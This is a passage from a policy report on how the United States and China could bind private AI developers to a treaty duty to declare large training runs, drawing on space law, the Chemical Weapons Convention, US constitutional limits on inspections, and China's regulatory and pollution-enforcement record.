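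The United States refused, partly because some American companies were already planning communications satellites (Inside Science, *To Boldly Go Where No Treaty Had Gone Before*, 2017). But American practice was less free-market than this suggests. In *The Origins of Authorisation*, von der Dunk (2011) points out that the US government did not expect entrepreneurs to go into space alone any time soon. In 1962 Congress chartered Comsat to run commercial satellite communications as a monopoly. Comsat had private shareholders, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors, so it was state-linked by this report's definition.

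In December 1962 the American delegation proposed instead that a state bear international responsibility for launches and pay for the damage they caused, according to Montgomery (2018) in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*. This gave the Soviet Union a government to hold accountable. The two sides settled on what von der Dunk calls "private activity but public responsibility", and the UN General Assembly adopted the compromise in a December 1963 declaration.

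Three years later, when the powers negotiated a binding treaty, the Soviet draft repeated the formula and the American draft had nothing comparable. Dembling and Arons, then lawyers at NASA, recorded in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967) that the American delegate accepted the Soviet text almost at once, asking only to replace "non-governmental bodies corporate" with "non-governmental entities".

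Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or private entities carry them out. States must ensure that those activities conform to the treaty, and private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Von der Dunk stresses how far this departs from the ordinary law, under which a state answers for private conduct only if it failed to exercise due diligence.

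But the negotiators never defined "national activities". Most lawyers think the phrase includes everything a country's nationals do in space. A minority think it means only activities attributable to the state under the general rules, so a government need only authorise and supervise the rest. In Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), the legal scholar Jack Wright Nelson argues that the two readings usually have the same result, because a government may not authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the government to do, and if it misses a violation, others can accuse it of failing to supervise.

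It can also be unclear which state is responsible. Von der Dunk describes one school of thought that ties responsibility to jurisdiction, because a state can control activities on its territory and those of its nationals. The 1979 Moon Agreement, which the major space powers have not joined, supports this reading. Its parties must ensure that private entities "under their jurisdiction" act only with authorisation and supervision. An AI treaty would raise the same issue if China had signed it, Malaysia had not, and a Chinese developer rented a data centre in Malaysia. Malaysia would have jurisdiction over the territory and China over the company, so the drafters would have to make clear that "jurisdiction" covered companies training models abroad.

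### Six decades of argument in Washington

The United States has been bound by Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty since 1967 but still has no general law to carry it out. Congress has instead legislated for particular activities. The Federal Communications Commission licenses satellite communications, the Department of Commerce licenses private satellites that take pictures of the Earth, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries. No agency has clear authority over newer activities such as repairing satellites or running a private space station.

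The FAA has tried to fill the gap when it reviews a rocket's cargo, with inconsistent results. Montgomery obtained some of the agency's letters through freedom of information requests. In 1999 the FAA withheld a favourable decision from a company planning a nuclear-powered space tug because no agency would supervise the tug in orbit. In 2004 it cleared a model orbital habitat from Bigelow Aerospace without raising that problem, but ten years later it would not give firm clearance for Bigelow's lunar habitat. In 2016 it approved a lunar mission by Moon Express, reasoning that it could hold the company to the promises in its application, but warned that later missions might require new powers from Congress.

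Montgomery, a space lawyer, argues that the FAA cannot block a company on the basis of Article VI because the article is not self-executing, so it has no force in domestic law until Congress acts. In Ground Based Space Matters' *By the Outer Space Treaty's Own Terms, The U.S. Complies*, she separately argues that the United States is meeting its international duty. The treaty does not define authorisation, supervision or the activities that need them, so in her view Congress may decide that some activities, such as an orchestra playing on the Moon, need no licence.

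The Obama White House was less confident, telling Congress in 2016 that existing laws gave no clear way to meet the Article VI obligation for new kinds of missions. Montgomery reads the report as implying that companies might not reach space without the oversight Article VI requires. Her reading of the treaty is possible, but if each country could exempt whatever it had not regulated, "continuing supervision" would require very little.

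Politicians have mostly disagreed about which department should be in charge and how much it should regulate. Obama's administration chose the Department of Transportation. Republicans preferred Commerce, and their bill nearly passed in 2018. A Biden proposal reached Congress in 2023 just as a House committee took up a very different bill, and both stalled, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026).

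The Trump administration has acted without Congress. After an August 2025 executive order, Commerce designed a certificate for new kinds of mission. Companies that volunteer submit one application, which Commerce circulates to the other agencies. Commerce selected four companies for a pilot in November 2026, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification*. Participants may still need separate permission from the FAA or the communications regulator.

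Dunstan (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, supports a light system of this kind but argues that Commerce has no power to create it, because Congress gave Commerce's space office the job of coordinating policy and a president cannot add regulatory powers by executive order. Dunstan also warns that if a mission Commerce had approved damaged a foreign satellite, the other country could argue that the United States was negligent in approving it under a system that broke American law.

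### What the wider duty would cost

Of the three wordings, only "ensure" removes most of the difference in treatment between state-linked and private developers. A government would have the duty even if it owned no shares in the company, and its rival would not have to prove a secret order. Much of the evidence, such as a law, a working agency and a record of penalties, would be public. The rival would still have to detect the training run, and a government could still pass a good law while secretly helping one company evade it.

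A government that had not supervised its developers would have the most to do. It would need to learn about training runs it previously had no reason to follow, gain the power to stop them, and pay for inspectors with the expertise to assess them. It would also take on legal risk from companies it did not control. If one of them hid a run, the government would have to show its rival that its supervision had been reasonable, perhaps by revealing how that supervision worked.

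This would probably be a bigger change for the United States than for China, although China would have to enforce the duty on local officials as well as companies. Space law is a discouraging precedent for the United States, and AI would be harder to supervise. Even a new kind of spacecraft has to launch on a licensed rocket, which gives the FAA a chance to examine it, whereas a developer can start a large training run without any comparable federal review.

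The United States could not excuse a breach by blaming Congress, because a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking an international obligation. If it joined a treaty that required it to "ensure" companies' compliance but had not yet passed a law binding them, the first hidden training run by an American company could put the country in breach.

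## What the United States would have to do to bind a private developer

If the president signed an agreement with China that contained the sample duty, American developers would not yet have to declare anything. Congress would probably have to pass a law first. An agency would then have to write rules, and companies could challenge both in court. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it went through these steps for the private chemical industry and submitted its first industry declarations more than two and a half years late.

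### From signature to statute

The Constitution lets the president make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present consent. It is easier for both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, as they do with trade deals, or for the president to conclude an executive agreement alone. But the Senate guards its role in arms control. When it consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that it intended to consider agreements limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way only as treaties. A president could reply that the sample duty limits nothing because it only requires a warning, but that argument would be much harder to make for a cap on training.

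Congress could approve the agreement and change domestic law in a single bill passed by both houses. A Senate vote alone usually changes nothing for companies. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had found that the United States broke a treaty on consular help by failing to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their rights, and that American courts had to review their convictions. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas's highest criminal court refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who was on death row, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that a treaty commits the country internationally but becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to carry it out or if the treaty is self-executing. It also held that the president cannot turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic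 law by issuing a memorandum.

An executive agreement would not work much better. The government had cited earlier cases in which presidents settled disputes with foreign countries on their own authority. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that those cases involved financial claims, which presidents had settled for generations without objection from Congress. An executive agreement binding OpenAI would have no such history to support it.

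The ruling leaves the president free to use powers that Congress has already granted. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to have the Department of Commerce require companies to report plans to train very large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president might therefore be able to start collecting declarations without a new law, but China would have reason to doubt that the requirement would last, since the next president could cancel it in a day.

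### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons that people can make from ordinary industrial goods. The law professor Rotunda pointed out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1998) that chemicals needed for mustard gas also go into pen ink. The treaty therefore covers private factories. Companies that handle certain chemicals must declare their activities, and inspectors from the treaty's organisation in The Hague make routine visits to declared sites. A member country that suspects a violation can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory.

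The Senate consented to the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and it took effect within days. The first industry declarations were due that July, but the Clinton administration did not sign an implementing law until October 1998, according to the Arms Control Association. An executive order divided the work among agencies in June 1999. The rules requiring companies to report and admit inspectors appeared in the Federal Register on 30 December 1999. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the system, dates the first American declarations to March 2000, while SIPRI's *Chemical and biological weapon* describes the country as being in technical non-compliance until April. Inspectors completed their first visit to an American company in May.

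The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, thought that this lapse had compromised American leadership and affected the treaty's wider implementation. A similar delay would do more damage to an AI agreement, because most of the chemical plants that missed the 1997 deadline were presumably still there to inspect in 2000, whereas a developer could train several generations of models in that time. Once the system was running, though, it handled a lot of paperwork, and by February 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security had submitted about 7,400 declarations and amendments.

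### Consent first, then a judge

The 1998 law, now in the *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title of the U.S. Code, requires officials to ask for consent before they enter a site. The site's owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge may refuse "for any reason or no reason". Officials can then ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the company present. The type of warrant they need depends on the kind of inspection.

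For a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant, but they do not have to suspect the company of anything. They must swear in an affidavit that the Chemical Weapons Convention is in force, that the site has to report under it, and that the treaty organisation chose the site by the agreed procedure, which for the lowest-risk chemicals is a weighted random draw. The affidavit must also list the items, documents and areas to be searched and give the earliest and latest dates for the inspection. For sites outside the highest-risk category, officials must also show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that year. If the affidavit meets these requirements, the judge must issue the warrant promptly.

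A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant. The government must show probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to expect evidence of a violation at that place. It must give the judge the accusing country's reasons and any evidence of its own. The warrant must name the documents, equipment and computers that inspectors may examine. Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law. The original civil penalty was up to $25,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company spending billions on training.

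The law also protects business secrets. Unless the convention requires it, inspectors may not look at financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data. The owner decides who takes samples, and the samples cannot leave the country for analysis. The Senate added that if an employee of the treaty organisation leaked an American company's secrets and the organisation did not lift that person's immunity from lawsuits, the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution. GAO's *Arms Control* (2000), testimony by congressional auditors, reported that the first seven companies inspected had generally been able to protect their proprietary information.

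The president can refuse any inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention that may threaten national security. Supporters of the treaty objected that blocking a challenge inspection violates one of its basic premises and may give other countries an excuse to do the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The objection is at least as strong for AI. If the president could keep inspectors out of any data centre with military customers, Chinese leaders would want the same power, and each government would worry most about the other's data centres that it could not inspect.

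### The fight over warrants

Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms pressed the Clinton administration into accepting the warrant rules, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper by opponents of the treaty. The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, supported the senators' position, and a treaty cannot override it. Rotunda quotes a 1957 Supreme Court opinion that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress from the Constitution's restraints.

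An early version of the implementing bill would have allowed challenge inspections on an administrative warrant and stopped courts from blocking them. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, rejected each possible legal ground for such searches. They thought a criminal warrant would usually fail because the accusing country does not have to produce evidence or reveal its source, so a judge could not tell whether to believe the accusation. They also rejected administrative warrants, which the Supreme Court had approved in 1967 for housing inspectors who follow an orderly plan and intrude only a little, because a challenge inspection singles out one site for a thorough search.

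Inspectors can also sometimes enter businesses in "pervasively regulated" industries without a warrant, because owners in those industries expect such inspections. Hersey and Ventura argued that pen factories and fertiliser makers do not expect them. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton 1992), a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, had earlier proposed that Congress bring declared chemical plants under this exception by writing a detailed regulatory scheme for them. Rotunda thought this impossible, because the exception depends on a long tradition of close supervision.

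Later case law favours Rotunda. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which concerned police checks of hotel guest registers, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Even if Congress began regulating frontier developers heavily, they would still lack a history of inspection.

The government might instead secure inspections through its contracts. Stockton argued that Washington could require contractors to accept inspections, at least where their work involved national security. Rotunda answered that Congress may not use its money to buy the surrender of constitutional rights. Even if Stockton is right, a developer that disliked the condition could give up the contract.

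The 1998 law mostly followed the critics. As Stockton had foreseen, this means the United States may be in breach of the treaty if a judge refuses a warrant for a challenge inspection. Hersey and Ventura's analysis is therefore more useful as a warning that the law might not deliver the inspections the country had promised than as an attack on the law itself. No one knows how often judges would refuse warrants, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years.

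### Does Congress have the power?

A developer might also argue that the federal government has no authority to regulate its laboratory. The best-known test of that argument is the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania who spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons law.

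In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention did not cover Carol Anne Bond, who had used toxic chemicals to try to injure another woman. The Court reasoned that states normally deal with purely local crimes, and that Congress must say so clearly if it wants a federal law to reach them. Many lawyers had expected a broader ruling, because the case gave the Court a chance to narrow its 1920 holding that Congress can carry out a valid treaty by statute even where it would otherwise lack the power.

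The majority in *Bond v. United States* did not change the 1920 rule from *Missouri v. Holland*. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, counts only three justices who would have let courts limit the subjects treaties may cover, and only two who would have narrowed Congress's power to implement treaties. He adds that Congress has other powers, including its power over interstate commerce.

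Frontier training is a large commercial activity that uses chips, capital and customers from all over the country, so a challenge on these grounds would probably fail. *Bond* matters more for small operators. The MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100 chips could cover a university laboratory or a rich hobbyist, and a court might not apply the law to them unless Congress had made clear that it should.

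### What a statute could settle for AI

Congress could solve many of the problems with the sample duty by ordinary legislation, but the treaty would still have to work within constitutional limits, which Congress cannot remove by statute.

| Part of the duty | What Congress could settle | Where the Constitution sets a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Threshold, deadlines, responsible agency, fines | Few obstacles if reports are factual and confidential |
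| Routine inspections | How to choose sites, what inspectors may see | No forced entry without a warrant, with rare exceptions |
| Challenge inspections | A fast court procedure, a clear offence | No criminal search without probable cause |
| Trade secrets | Confidentiality rules, a way to claim compensation | No taking of property without payment |
| Bans on research | Narrow definitions of the banned work | Freedom of speech, especially to publish |

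The first row lists much of what the United States lacks today. Creating an office that receives declarations and fines companies for withholding them requires votes in Congress, a budget and staff who understand large computing clusters, but no constitutional amendment or new legal theory.

### A warrant for a data centre

For routine inspections of data centres, Congress could copy the chemical law closely. To get a warrant, officials would swear that the agreement was in force, that the site held enough chips to fall under it, and that the joint secretariat had chosen the site by an agreed rule. The warrant would list the chip inventory, the records of chip use and perhaps the electricity meters. It would need to exclude items such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and other customers' files.

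The U.S. law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps inspectors away from research data unless the convention requires access. Copying that clause for AI would be a mistake, because a developer could say that every record of a training run is research data. An AI treaty would have to name the records inspectors need.

Challenge inspections would be harder. Chinese satellites might show that a data centre in Texas was giving off far more heat than its declared work could explain, but heat alone would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions. A judge might well want more evidence before allowing an inspection. China's better evidence might come from an informant or an intercepted message, which it would not want to describe to an American court. The FBI could supply chip purchase records or an employee's testimony, but the inspection would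 then depend on how hard the accused country's own police were willing to work.

It is also unclear whose consent would count. In a rented data centre, the cloud company runs the building and keeps the records of chip use, the developer owns the code and the model, and other customers may have files on neighbouring machines. The chemical law lets officials seek consent from the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge, so the cloud company could probably let inspectors into the building, but its consent might not entitle them to open the developer's files. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's house, and a developer would argue that rented servers are similar.

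The cloud company's records are a safer source. In 1976 the Court held that bank customers had no constitutional right to privacy in the bank's records of their accounts. A 2018 ruling on mobile-phone location data narrowed that rule, but the government can still get ordinary business records more easily than a customer's files. The sample duty relies mainly on the data centre's records, so inspectors could often check a declaration without examining the developer's code. A company that trains in its own data centre is in a stronger position, because no outside landlord or supplier holds the evidence.

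### Secrets, compensation and speech

Trade secrets are property under American law. If an inspector stole one, Rotunda argues, the government would owe the company compensation under the Fifth Amendment because it had let the inspector in. The amount would depend on the owner's loss rather than the thief's gain. A frontier developer could lose billions of dollars if a training method were stolen, and it might have to prove the theft after the inspector had returned to China. The 1998 chemical weapons law partly addressed this problem by letting companies sue the United States for property that inspectors took.

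Congress could reduce the compensation the government might owe. Stockton suggested warning regulated companies in advance that inspectors might see their secrets, which would make it harder for them to claim later that the government had broken a promise of confidentiality. But Rotunda stresses that compensation does not make an illegal search legal, so Congress could not replace the warrant with damages paid afterwards.

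Rotunda also believed that a right of entry is itself a taking, even if the inspector steals nothing. The Supreme Court moved partly toward this view in 2021, when it ruled that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms, but it said that government health and safety inspections generally do not count as takings. A court would have to decide whether a visit by a joint US-Chinese team was similar enough to an ordinary inspection to be treated the same way.

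Free speech would be a weaker objection to the sample duty, because a developer that files a confidential report on its computing can still write and publish what it likes. In a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It also said that the government has more room to regulate code than to regulate political speech, because code makes machines do things. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech at all. The MIRI draft would be much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because its research bans could stop scientists from working on and sharing ideas.

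### What the states already require

Some states have begun to regulate frontier developers, but Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

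These laws would give a federal agency a start. Companies are already working out whether they count as large developers, appointing people to file reports and, in Illinois, preparing for auditors. An employee who knew about a hidden training run would also have some legal protection in California. But the laws deal mainly with safety plans and incidents. They do not set up a system for warning a foreign government before training begins or give foreign inspectors a right to enter a data centre.

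Stricter state laws would still leave gaps. California cannot send its officials into a data centre in Texas, and the Constitution forbids states to make treaties of their own. A state can also repeal its law, or Congress can override it, without China's consent. But the federal government could use the states as partners. In *Bond*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the chemical weapons treaty lets each country enforce it through national or local authorities, and an AI treaty could do the same. Congress might then accept a company's filing with California as part of its federal declaration.

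The United States would remain responsible under international law if one of its states failed to carry out its part of a treaty. The International Court of Justice ordered the United States to prevent the execution of José Medellín, but Texas executed him in August 2008, a few months after the Supreme Court ruled against him. The international court later found the United States in breach of its order.

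## What China would have to do to bind its developers

China could probably write the sample duty into domestic law faster than the United States. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations on chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995, and China ratified the treaty in April 1997, four days before it took effect. The United States did not submit its first industry declarations until 2000. It is harder to predict whether Chinese developers would obey the rule, because Chinese companies have sometimes broken national rules for years before the central government stepped in.

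### From the Party leadership to a company

China's treaty procedure law, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1990), gives the State Council the power to conclude treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, must ratify political treaties, treaties that conflict with Chinese law and any others whose parties have agreed to require ratification. Some lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval, and others only have to be put on record after signing. Beijing could therefore agree to a voluntary exchange of warnings without ratification, but a binding duty to declare training runs would almost certainly have to go to the Standing Committee.

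The Communist Party's leadership would approve the treaty before the Standing Committee voted on it, so a rejection like those that American presidents fear from the Senate is very unlikely. Since January 2023, officials have had to report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). Ministry lawyers also check the text against existing law before anyone signs.

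The government would then need to tell developers what to file. China's constitution does not settle whether treaties apply directly in domestic law, and in technical fields the State Council or a ministry usually writes regulations. Binding UN Security Council sanctions take a shorter route. The foreign ministry publishes a notice, and Article 35 of the Foreign Relations Law requires every organisation in China to comply with it (Xinhua, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). An AI agreement with Washington would fall outside that article, but a State Council regulation could work in much the same way.

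The Foreign Relations Law also gives Beijing a legal argument for not fully complying with a treaty. Article 30 commits China to fulfil its treaties in good faith, but under Article 31 their implementation must not undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests. Rudolf (2023), in *China's Foreign Relations Law*, calls this the law's most concerning provision, because the wording is vague and officials could read it more broadly as relations with the United States worsen. The clause would not excuse a breach under international law, but a ministry could cite it at home to refuse an awkward inspection. American law similarly lets the president block chemical weapons inspections on national security grounds.

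### Who would receive the declarations

China carries out the chemical weapons ban through national and local offices. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), describes a joint meeting of ministries that handles major questions, a permanent office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, provincial agencies, and city and county offices in areas with large chemical industries. Hong Kong and Macao write their own rules and send their declarations through Beijing. An AI agreement would need a similar arrangement for Hong Kong, or a mainland developer might train models there without breaking mainland rules.

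This system handles many inspections. China (2023) told the treaty organisation that it had more declared and inspected facilities than any other member, and that it had received 75 industrial inspections between 2018 and 2022. By March 2025, inspectors had made 710 visits to China, probably including visits to sites where Japanese troops abandoned chemical weapons in the Second World War. China also said that every inspection report confirmed its good faith. That is its own assessment, but the visits show that Chinese companies can routinely receive foreign inspectors.

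Even with this experience, some companies struggle to fill in the forms correctly. China compiled a catalogue of about 9,000 chemicals to help them classify their products. It also urged the treaty organisation to avoid extra burdens on industry and to limit disruption to production. Chinese negotiators would probably make similar demands on behalf of AI developers.

No Chinese office is known to keep equivalent records of training runs. The Cyberspace Administration registers AI services, the industry ministry oversees telecoms and much of the computing industry, the commerce ministry controls exports, and the state planning agency influences where companies build large data centres. They could coordinate through a joint meeting like the one for chemicals, but one of them would still have to receive developers' declarations and employ people who could tell whether the figures were plausible.

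### What officials can already demand

China's most developed tool is registration. Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. They must also test them by asking a model thousands of questions about sensitive subjects, and at least 90% of its answers must be "correct" (Sheehan, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026). By 31 October 2026, companies had registered 1,245 AI services and 955 applications that use registered models (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

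Registration comes too late for the sample duty, because a company registers a finished service rather than a planned training run. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a model far above the treaty threshold, keep it for internal use and not have to register it. But regulators have learned which companies build models and whom to contact at each one. Sheehan writes that regulators had only a crude understanding of the technology in 2022, and that years of frequent meetings with companies have improved it a good deal.

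Export controls could soon give officials more information about the models themselves. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would prohibit exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data and for agents used in defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

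The ministries invited comments until 15 November, but companies had to register some transfers in advance from the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad. These controls apply when technology leaves the country, so they would not reveal a training run whose results stayed in China. But officials may have to ask how a developer trained a model to decide whether it contains restricted technology.

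Officials also discuss future rules with companies in private. In the month before 8 July 2026, the commerce ministry led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks covered unreleased models, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The ministry could also use such talks to ask when a company's next large training run will start.

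*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that China's Cyberspace Administration summoned seven AI companies in September and questioned staff at two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic had accused the seven of passing customers' requests to its Claude models to collect the answers, in roughly 190 million exchanges. The regulator wanted to know whether users' data had reached Anthropic. It did not need a court's permission to summon anyone, and by 22 September it had not decided on a penalty.

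The regulator acted within about two weeks of Anthropic's accusation, but the case is weaker evidence that it can detect violations, because an American company's report prompted the investigation. Beijing also had its own reason to act, since it restricts what data can leave the country. Under the sample duty, officials would have to investigate a Chinese developer partly to reassure the United States.

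### The case for easy compliance

These powers support the view that a strong state could easily carry out an AI treaty. Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that courts, companies, journalists and campaign groups all shape American AI policy, while in China experts and citizens can comment only within limits the state sets. Founders have learned to defer to the state. The authorities barred executives of the start-up Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, and in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion deal.

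Orders can also take effect quickly. The Cyberspace Administration published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version came into force that August. A company can sue a government agency in China, but courts cannot strike down a State Council regulation, and judges work under Party leadership. A Chinese developer is therefore very unlikely to delay the sample duty by suing, as an American company might.

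Experience with registration suggests the burden would be bearable. Some companies waited several months for approval at first, and others gave up on generative AI and moved into industrial uses. Yet Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones over the same period. Sheehan credits mainly their engineers and resources, but also the government's habit of issuing narrow rules quickly and leaving details to technical standards that companies help to write.

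Chinese developers can weaken a rule before it takes effect, even if they may not be able to defeat it in court. China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have made companies responsible for the legality and accuracy of their training data. After months of criticism from industry and academics, the regulator softened the accuracy requirement and exempted models that the public cannot use.

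A quick order is also easy to reverse. China could cancel a ministry notice, perhaps without telling anyone, as easily as President Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting requirement. A published State Council regulation would give the United States better evidence of China's commitment than private instructions to a few founders, even if the instructions had more effect at first.

### Testing a treaty plan against Chinese politics

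Some plans for AI treaties rely on a national regulator that can resist pressure from companies and politicians. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a twenty-year ban on developing superintelligence and licences for models above certain sizes. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce these rules. They could halt training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. Given the incentives of Chinese officials and companies, this plan could fail in several ways.

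The regulator would probably not be independent. When China set up an electricity regulator in 2003, the state planning agency kept control of prices, and the government abolished the new body ten years later. In November 2020 the authorities stopped the payments company Ant's stock-market listing two days before trading was due to begin. The securities regulator had approved it only weeks earlier, but Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had since publicly criticised financial regulation. Chinese regulators can use enormous power when the leadership wants them to. An AI regulator would have to restrain developers while the same leadership pressed for faster progress. It might let a favoured laboratory slightly understate the size of one training run, and then find it harder to object to a larger understatement next time.

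Local officials could obstruct the treaty even if the national regulator was determined to enforce it. They want the growth, investment and prestige that AI companies bring to their area. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) advertises the city's more than 200 registered models, about 30% of the national total. Companies begin their registration at a local office of the internet regulator. If the sample duty used the same offices, the first officials to read a suspicious declaration would work for a city that was competing for the developer. Poorer provinces that are counting on data centres would have a similar reason to ask few questions.

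China often enforces its rules in campaigns, with intense activity for a few months and much less afterwards. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the Cyberspace Administration took action against more than 3,500 AI products. The sample duty, however, needs somebody to check declarations every month, and a developer that knew the pattern could wait for a campaign to end.

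Developers have commercial reasons to evade the rule as well. Competition among Chinese technology companies is fierce, and their internal checks can be weak. In 2023 Google suspended the shopping app Pinduoduo after security researchers found that versions of it exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. A Chinese or American AI developer might similarly underreport the computing power it uses or use chips that officials do not know about.

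Finally, the leadership could change its mind about the treaty. Chinese developers still rely partly on foreign chips, so Beijing has something to lose if Washington answers a breach with tighter export controls. As Chinese chips improve, that threat will weaken. The United States already has less to fear from such pressure, so its commitment is also open to doubt.

All these weaknesses are plausible, but they do not show how often Chinese enforcement fails or whether the central government can fix it. China's record on pollution and nuclear safety is better evidence.

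### How Beijing cut its smog

In September 2013 the State Council told the region around the capital to cut its fine-particle pollution by 25% by 2017. At first, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their heavy industry by under-reporting emissions, disabling air monitors and delaying enforcement. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an, outside that region, stuffed cotton into air monitors to lower the pollution readings, and a court sent them to prison.

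Companies' own figures had similar problems. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond (2018) compared readings from sulphur dioxide monitors at Chinese coal power plants with satellite data. After tougher limits took effect in 2014, the monitors showed concentrations falling by about 14% on average. But in the regions with the strictest limits, the satellite data did not confirm the large reductions that plants reported.

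The central government began sending its own inspection teams in 2016, bypassing the local environmental bureaus. By the end of 2017 the teams had covered every province, and their visits had led to penalties for about 29,000 companies and discipline for about 18,000 officials. The fines totalled about 1.4 billion yuan, or less than 50,000 yuan per company. Many firms could easily afford that, so the threat to officials' careers probably did more to change behaviour. Average fine-particle levels in Beijing fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017, although favourable weather helped towards the end.

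Once the central government stopped depending on local officials for information, it could force thousands of companies to change within a few years. A similar delay would do more harm with AI because developers train new models quickly.

### A banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11 is a closer parallel because a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required countries to stop producing this ozone-destroying gas by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly to the area around Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012.

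Manufacturers were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used it. One source said local officers would phone before a city inspection so that the factory could shut down in time.

Chinese officials at first disputed the scale of the problem, but they also inspected foam factories, prosecuted illegal producers and posted supervisors at plants that make the gas's main ingredient. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, below their level before the rise. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

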